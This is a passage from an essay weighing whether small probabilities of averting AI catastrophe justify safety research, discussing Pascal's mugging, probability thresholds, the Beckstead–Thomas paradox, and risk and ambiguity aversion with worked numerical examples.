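One commenter on Thornley's post replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a government should do, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this is safe to assume about governments, but he thinks the step from "doom is likely" to "I can avert it" is far too doubtful to leave unstated when the "I" is an individual.

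### How small is the chance?

Thornley believes an individual's chance is high enough, because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four steps away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure, and a chance can be much better than one in a bajillion and still be tiny. As an invented example, suppose each of the four steps has a one in ten chance of passing a good argument on, and a leader who accepts it lowers the risk of doom by one percentage point. The person who started the chain then has a one in a million chance of averting doom. However, people with bad arguments are just as close to those leaders.

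We can estimate the effect of a year of research from the effect of the whole field. If 10,000 researcher-years lower the risk by one percentage point, the average year lowers it by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives in expectation. On the square-root curve from the first section, one further year would add half as much. The researcher will almost certainly never save anyone by averting doom, but the expected number of lives saved is still far higher than the ten that \$40,000 would save if given to the charities in earlier examples.

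The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and a sceptic may doubt that it is even roughly right. Suppose the sceptic thinks the research has either this effect or none. The research would still save more lives in expectation than the donation if the sceptic thinks the guess has more than a one in 800 chance of being right. If the research could also do harm, that chance would have to be higher.

### Voting, seat belts and engine failures

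People often act on chances this small without feeling tricked. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flying hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Any given pilot will probably never need the training, but hardly anyone thinks it is foolish.

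Voting is similar. The essay puts the chance of casting the deciding vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an election with 20 million voters, it might be one in 4 million. If the better party would benefit each of 40 million citizens by \$100, the total benefit is \$4 billion and the vote is worth \$1,000 in expectation. Someone who ignored all chances below one in a million could not count this benefit as a reason to vote.

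Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion. With only 8 billion lives at stake, a chance that small would save 0.000008 lives on average.

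Crash statistics show how often a seat belt saves someone, and past elections show how often the result is close, but nobody has comparable data on averting doom, which weakens the comparison. One commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* therefore suggests that a small probability is Pascalian only if it lacks good evidence. On this view, a well-supported one in a trillion chance of preventing an asteroid impact should be taken at face value, but a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so people should reduce it, and by more when the promised impact is greater. If your credence in the stranger's promise halves each time he doubles it, he gains nothing by promising more.

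The essay agrees that weak evidence matters but favors adjusting the number over having a separate rule for Pascalian cases, which seems better. Someone who finds the arguments about AI outlandish can cut the estimate from one in a million to one in a hundred million, which still leaves 80 lives a year in expectation, and then treat the lower figure like any other.

### One person or the whole group?

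How small a chance is also depends on whether the choice is a single act or a repeated one. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who did this once would probably be fine, but someone who did it every day for seventy years would have about an 18% chance of being seriously hurt.

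A commenter on Thornley's post makes the same point about altruism. If a very large number of actions would together save everyone, it would be absurd to reject each one because its own chance of helping is tiny. Likewise, 10,000 altruists would want to live in a world where they all reduce the risk from AI. The commenter grants that there is a difference between what the group should want and what one member should do.

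The size of the group's chance helps to distinguish safety work from a mugging. On the assumption above, the 10,000 researcher-years together have a one in a hundred chance of averting doom, and each year's chance is small only because it is a small share of that. But if a million people each gave the stranger a wallet, their combined chance of a payoff would still be tiny, because they would all be relying on the same improbable claim. Adding people also doesn't raise the chance for the polarised person from an earlier section, who thinks that not even the whole field can change the outcome. And a good chance for the group isn't enough to justify joining it, since one more person may still add close to nothing.

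The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against maximising expected value on the grounds that people live only once. Someone who takes the same gamble thousands of times can expect an average result close to the expected value, but people don't live long enough to expect a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this argument is more convincing for decisions about one's own life than for moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices. If all of them maximise expected value, some very unlikely gambles will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people, thinking about a long series of decisions, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value.

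These replies work best when the gambles are independent. A hundred unrelated efforts, each with a 1% chance of preventing a different disaster, have a 63% chance of at least one success. Safety researchers are all trying to prevent the same disaster, so their gambles aren't independent. The whole field's 10,000 years of work have a 99% chance of making no difference to whether doom happens. Someone who wants altruists as a group to be fairly sure of achieving something has a reason to spread people across several problems, but not to leave AI out.

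### A paradox for every theory

Refusing all long shots is harder to defend than it sounds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, which looks like a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and keeps making offers on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises $10^{50,000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and the person dies that night.

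Every trade looks sensible, but making them all looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must accept one of three uncomfortable conclusions:

- **Recklessness:** it can be right to give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, even a slight fall in the chance of a benefit outweighs any increase in its size.
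- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Recklessness and timidity both have serious drawbacks. A reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. Under one popular approach to moral uncertainty, anyone who gives recklessness even slight credence has to act recklessly.

To show what is wrong with timidity, they describe a raffle with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a change to the raffle raises the number saved to 10,000 in 99% of wins but lowers it to 999 in the other 1%. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle is better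 than the original. A timid theory may imply that it isn't, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

Timid theories can also make distant events matter in strange ways. If the total value of happy lives has a ceiling, how much it matters to save people on Earth could depend on how many happy lives there have been in other galaxies.

Wilkinson thinks such problems are worse than fanaticism. His main example is a choice between spending \$2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life and on research into positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. Fanaticism implies that the research is the better choice even if it has only one chance in $10^{100}$ of succeeding. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but doubts that such intuitions are reliable. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure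 against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That is good evidence that people neglect small chances, but not good evidence that they are wrong about chances as small as one in $10^{100}$.

A fanatic who counts enough future people would hardly need to know p(doom). The optimist, the moderate and the pessimist would all find safety work worthwhile, and so would the polarised person once they admitted a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. But a fanatic would also have to drop safety work for any project that offered a tiny chance of something even greater.

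The case for AI safety work based on people now alive doesn't depend on fanaticism. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still act on a one in a million chance of saving 8 billion people. That chance is 800 times what is needed to match, in expected lives saved, a donation that saves ten people.

### Where would a cut-off have to lie?

Another way to resist the stranger is to ignore any chance below some threshold. Monton defends this rule and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter in 1714.

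Beckstead and Thomas consider the usual version of the rule for ignoring small chances fatally flawed, because almost any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a tiny chance of each exact way those years could go, and a rule that ignored all of those chances would give the ten years no value. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that the rule needs a way to tell which small chances to ignore, and that one kind of procedure for doing so leads back to fanatical verdicts. Beckstead and Thomas suggest repairing the rule by ranking a choice's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring those at either extreme, except to break ties, if the chance of anything as bad or as good is below the threshold.

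Under this repaired rule, a high p(doom) does protect safety work from being dismissed. For the moderate, a year of research raises the chance of survival from 50% to 50.0001%. Both doom and survival are far too probable to ignore, so the difference counts in full. Someone could use the rule to dismiss safety work only if they put the probability of doom, or of survival, below the threshold. The optimist's 3.5% p(doom) and the pessimist's 3.5% chance of survival are both far above any threshold people are likely to propose.

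But the same reasoning would make you hand over the wallet in Thornley's alley, where heaven and hell are each about 50% likely. To refuse, you would have to apply the threshold to the chance of making a difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who use a threshold to avoid work on extinction risk must also apply it to that chance. The next table shows what a threshold would then have to exclude. As before, the optimist and the pessimist expect a tenth of the moderate's effect.

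| Amount of work | Moderate's chance of averting doom | Optimist's or pessimist's chance |
|---|---|---|
| The field's 10,000 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A forty-year career | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| One year | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| One working day | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Under a threshold of one in 100,000, the moderate should take up the career but not work in any particular year of it. A threshold that also excluded the career would have to be above one in 25,000, and anyone using it could cross the road without looking. A threshold that excluded the whole field would have to be above one in a hundred, and the taxi passenger from the first section could then ignore a 1% risk of a fatal crash.

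If people ignored chances below a threshold between one in 25,000 and one in 250,000, the moderate could still justify a career in safety, but the other two could not. Such a rule increases the advantage of a middling p(doom), but only because of where the threshold is set. A much lower threshold, such as one in a trillion, would exclude the stranger without excluding any of the work in the table. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that even people who ignore very small chances should give priority to the long-term future.

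### Wanting to have made a difference

Many people who accept these calculations would still rather give to a health charity because they want to be reasonably sure of having helped someone. Greaves and colleagues trace this preference to risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain \$100 to even chances of \$50 and \$150. Someone can be risk-averse about the good they personally do or about how well the world turns out, and these two attitudes can favour opposite choices.

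Suppose a person values outcomes by the square root of the number of lives, a simple way to represent aversion to risk. They can either spend a year on research or make a donation that saves ten people, who will die anyway if doom happens. If they apply the square root to the lives they personally save, averting doom counts as about 89,000 and saving ten people as 3.2. For the moderate, the research has a one in a million chance of success, so it is worth 0.09, while the donation is worth half of 3.2, or 1.6.

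If they instead apply the square root to the number of people alive in the end, the donation adds almost nothing, because ten more people hardly matter among 8 billion. The research protects against the worst outcome, so aversion to this kind of risk makes it more attractive:

| Attitude to risk | Optimist | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Research is 83 times as good | Research is 1,600 times as good | Research is 2,300 times as good |
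| Averse to risk in how the world turns out | Research is 170 times as good | Research is 3,200 times as good | Research is 4,600 times as good |
| Averse to risk in one's own difference | Donation is 340 times as good | Donation is 18 times as good | Donation is 12 times as good |

All three people should choose research in the first two rows and the donation in the last, so p(doom) changes the margin but not the decision. (The comparison is most favourable to research for the pessimist because doom will probably undo the donation.)

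Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make isn't purely benevolent. In one of their examples, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. You can add 10 either way, giving 20 or 10. Or you can add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, giving 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option is better for the world, because the chance of getting 10 is the same and the other outcome is slightly better. Yet someone who wants to be sure of having helped will choose the first. Under the square-root rule, they would choose it unless the second option added more than 40 on tails.

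Such people can also defeat their own purpose as a group. Suppose two donors can each either save two lives for certain, while causing a harm as bad as losing a tenth of a life, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are arranged so that exactly one of the two succeeds. The donors are then certain to save four lives between them if both gamble, but achieve the equivalent of only 3.8 if both play safe.

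This argument applies less neatly to AI safety. If 10,000 people each gave up a year of research to make the donation, together they would save 100,000 lives unless doom happened, but lose a 1% chance of saving 8 billion. That is far worse in expectation. But while the two donors were certain to do worse by playing safe, these 10,000 people might not, because their research would most likely have changed nothing.

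People may also want to make a difference because it would give their lives meaning, as Greaves and colleagues suggest. That is a respectable motive, but someone who chooses the donation for this reason should at least know that they are giving up some expected benefit to others to feel surer that their own life has meaning.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Some people mind unknown probabilities more than small ones. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win \$100 if you draw a ball of a colour named in advance. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 how many people prefer the first urn whichever colour is named. No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the first urn for red must think the second has less than a 50% chance of giving red, and the same goes for black,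 but the two chances must add up to 100%.

This attitude, called ambiguity aversion, seems to favour health charities because trials have measured what bednets do, whereas the effect of safety research is mostly guesswork. One way to model it is to take the highest and lowest expected values that the evidence allows and average them, giving the lowest a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\text{value}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{highest}+\alpha\times\text{lowest}$$

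Suppose the moderate thinks a year of research lowers the risk by between zero and two in a million, which would save between zero and 16,000 lives. The research still beats the donation unless $\alpha$ is above 0.999. For the optimist and the pessimist, whose ranges are a tenth as wide, the limit is still above 0.99, so any of the three would have to put almost all the weight on the worst case to reject the research.

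The answer changes if the research might do harm. If its effect could be anywhere from raising the risk by one in a million to lowering it by three in a million, the midpoint is the same as before, but the moderate should prefer the donation once $\alpha$ is above about 0.75. This threshold is nearly the same for the optimist and the pessimist, because their best and worst cases shrink together. So for an ambiguity-averse person, doubt about whether the work helps or harms matters much more than p(doom).

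Ambiguity aversion, like risk aversion, can apply to one's own effect or to the state of the world. Greaves and colleagues show that people who dislike ambiguity in their own effect can again do worse as a group. Suppose two people bet on urns to save lives, one on red and the other on black. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both bet on the same urn and share a single draw, exactly one wins, so choosing the unknown urn is certain to save more lives. Each may still choose the known urn to avoid ambiguity about their own bet.

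Someone who instead dislikes ambiguity about the fate of the world already faces it, because nobody knows the risk of doom. Suppose research removes two millionths of the risk, whatever it is, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, ambiguity aversion makes the research 48% more valuable than it would be at the midpoint, because the research does the most good in the worst case. The increase is 43% if the risk is between 1% and 6%, but less than 2% if it is between 94% and 99%. If research instead multiplies the odds of survival, it achieves less when the risk is 99% than when it is 94%, so ambiguity aversion gives a person with a very high p(doom) a reason to value it less.
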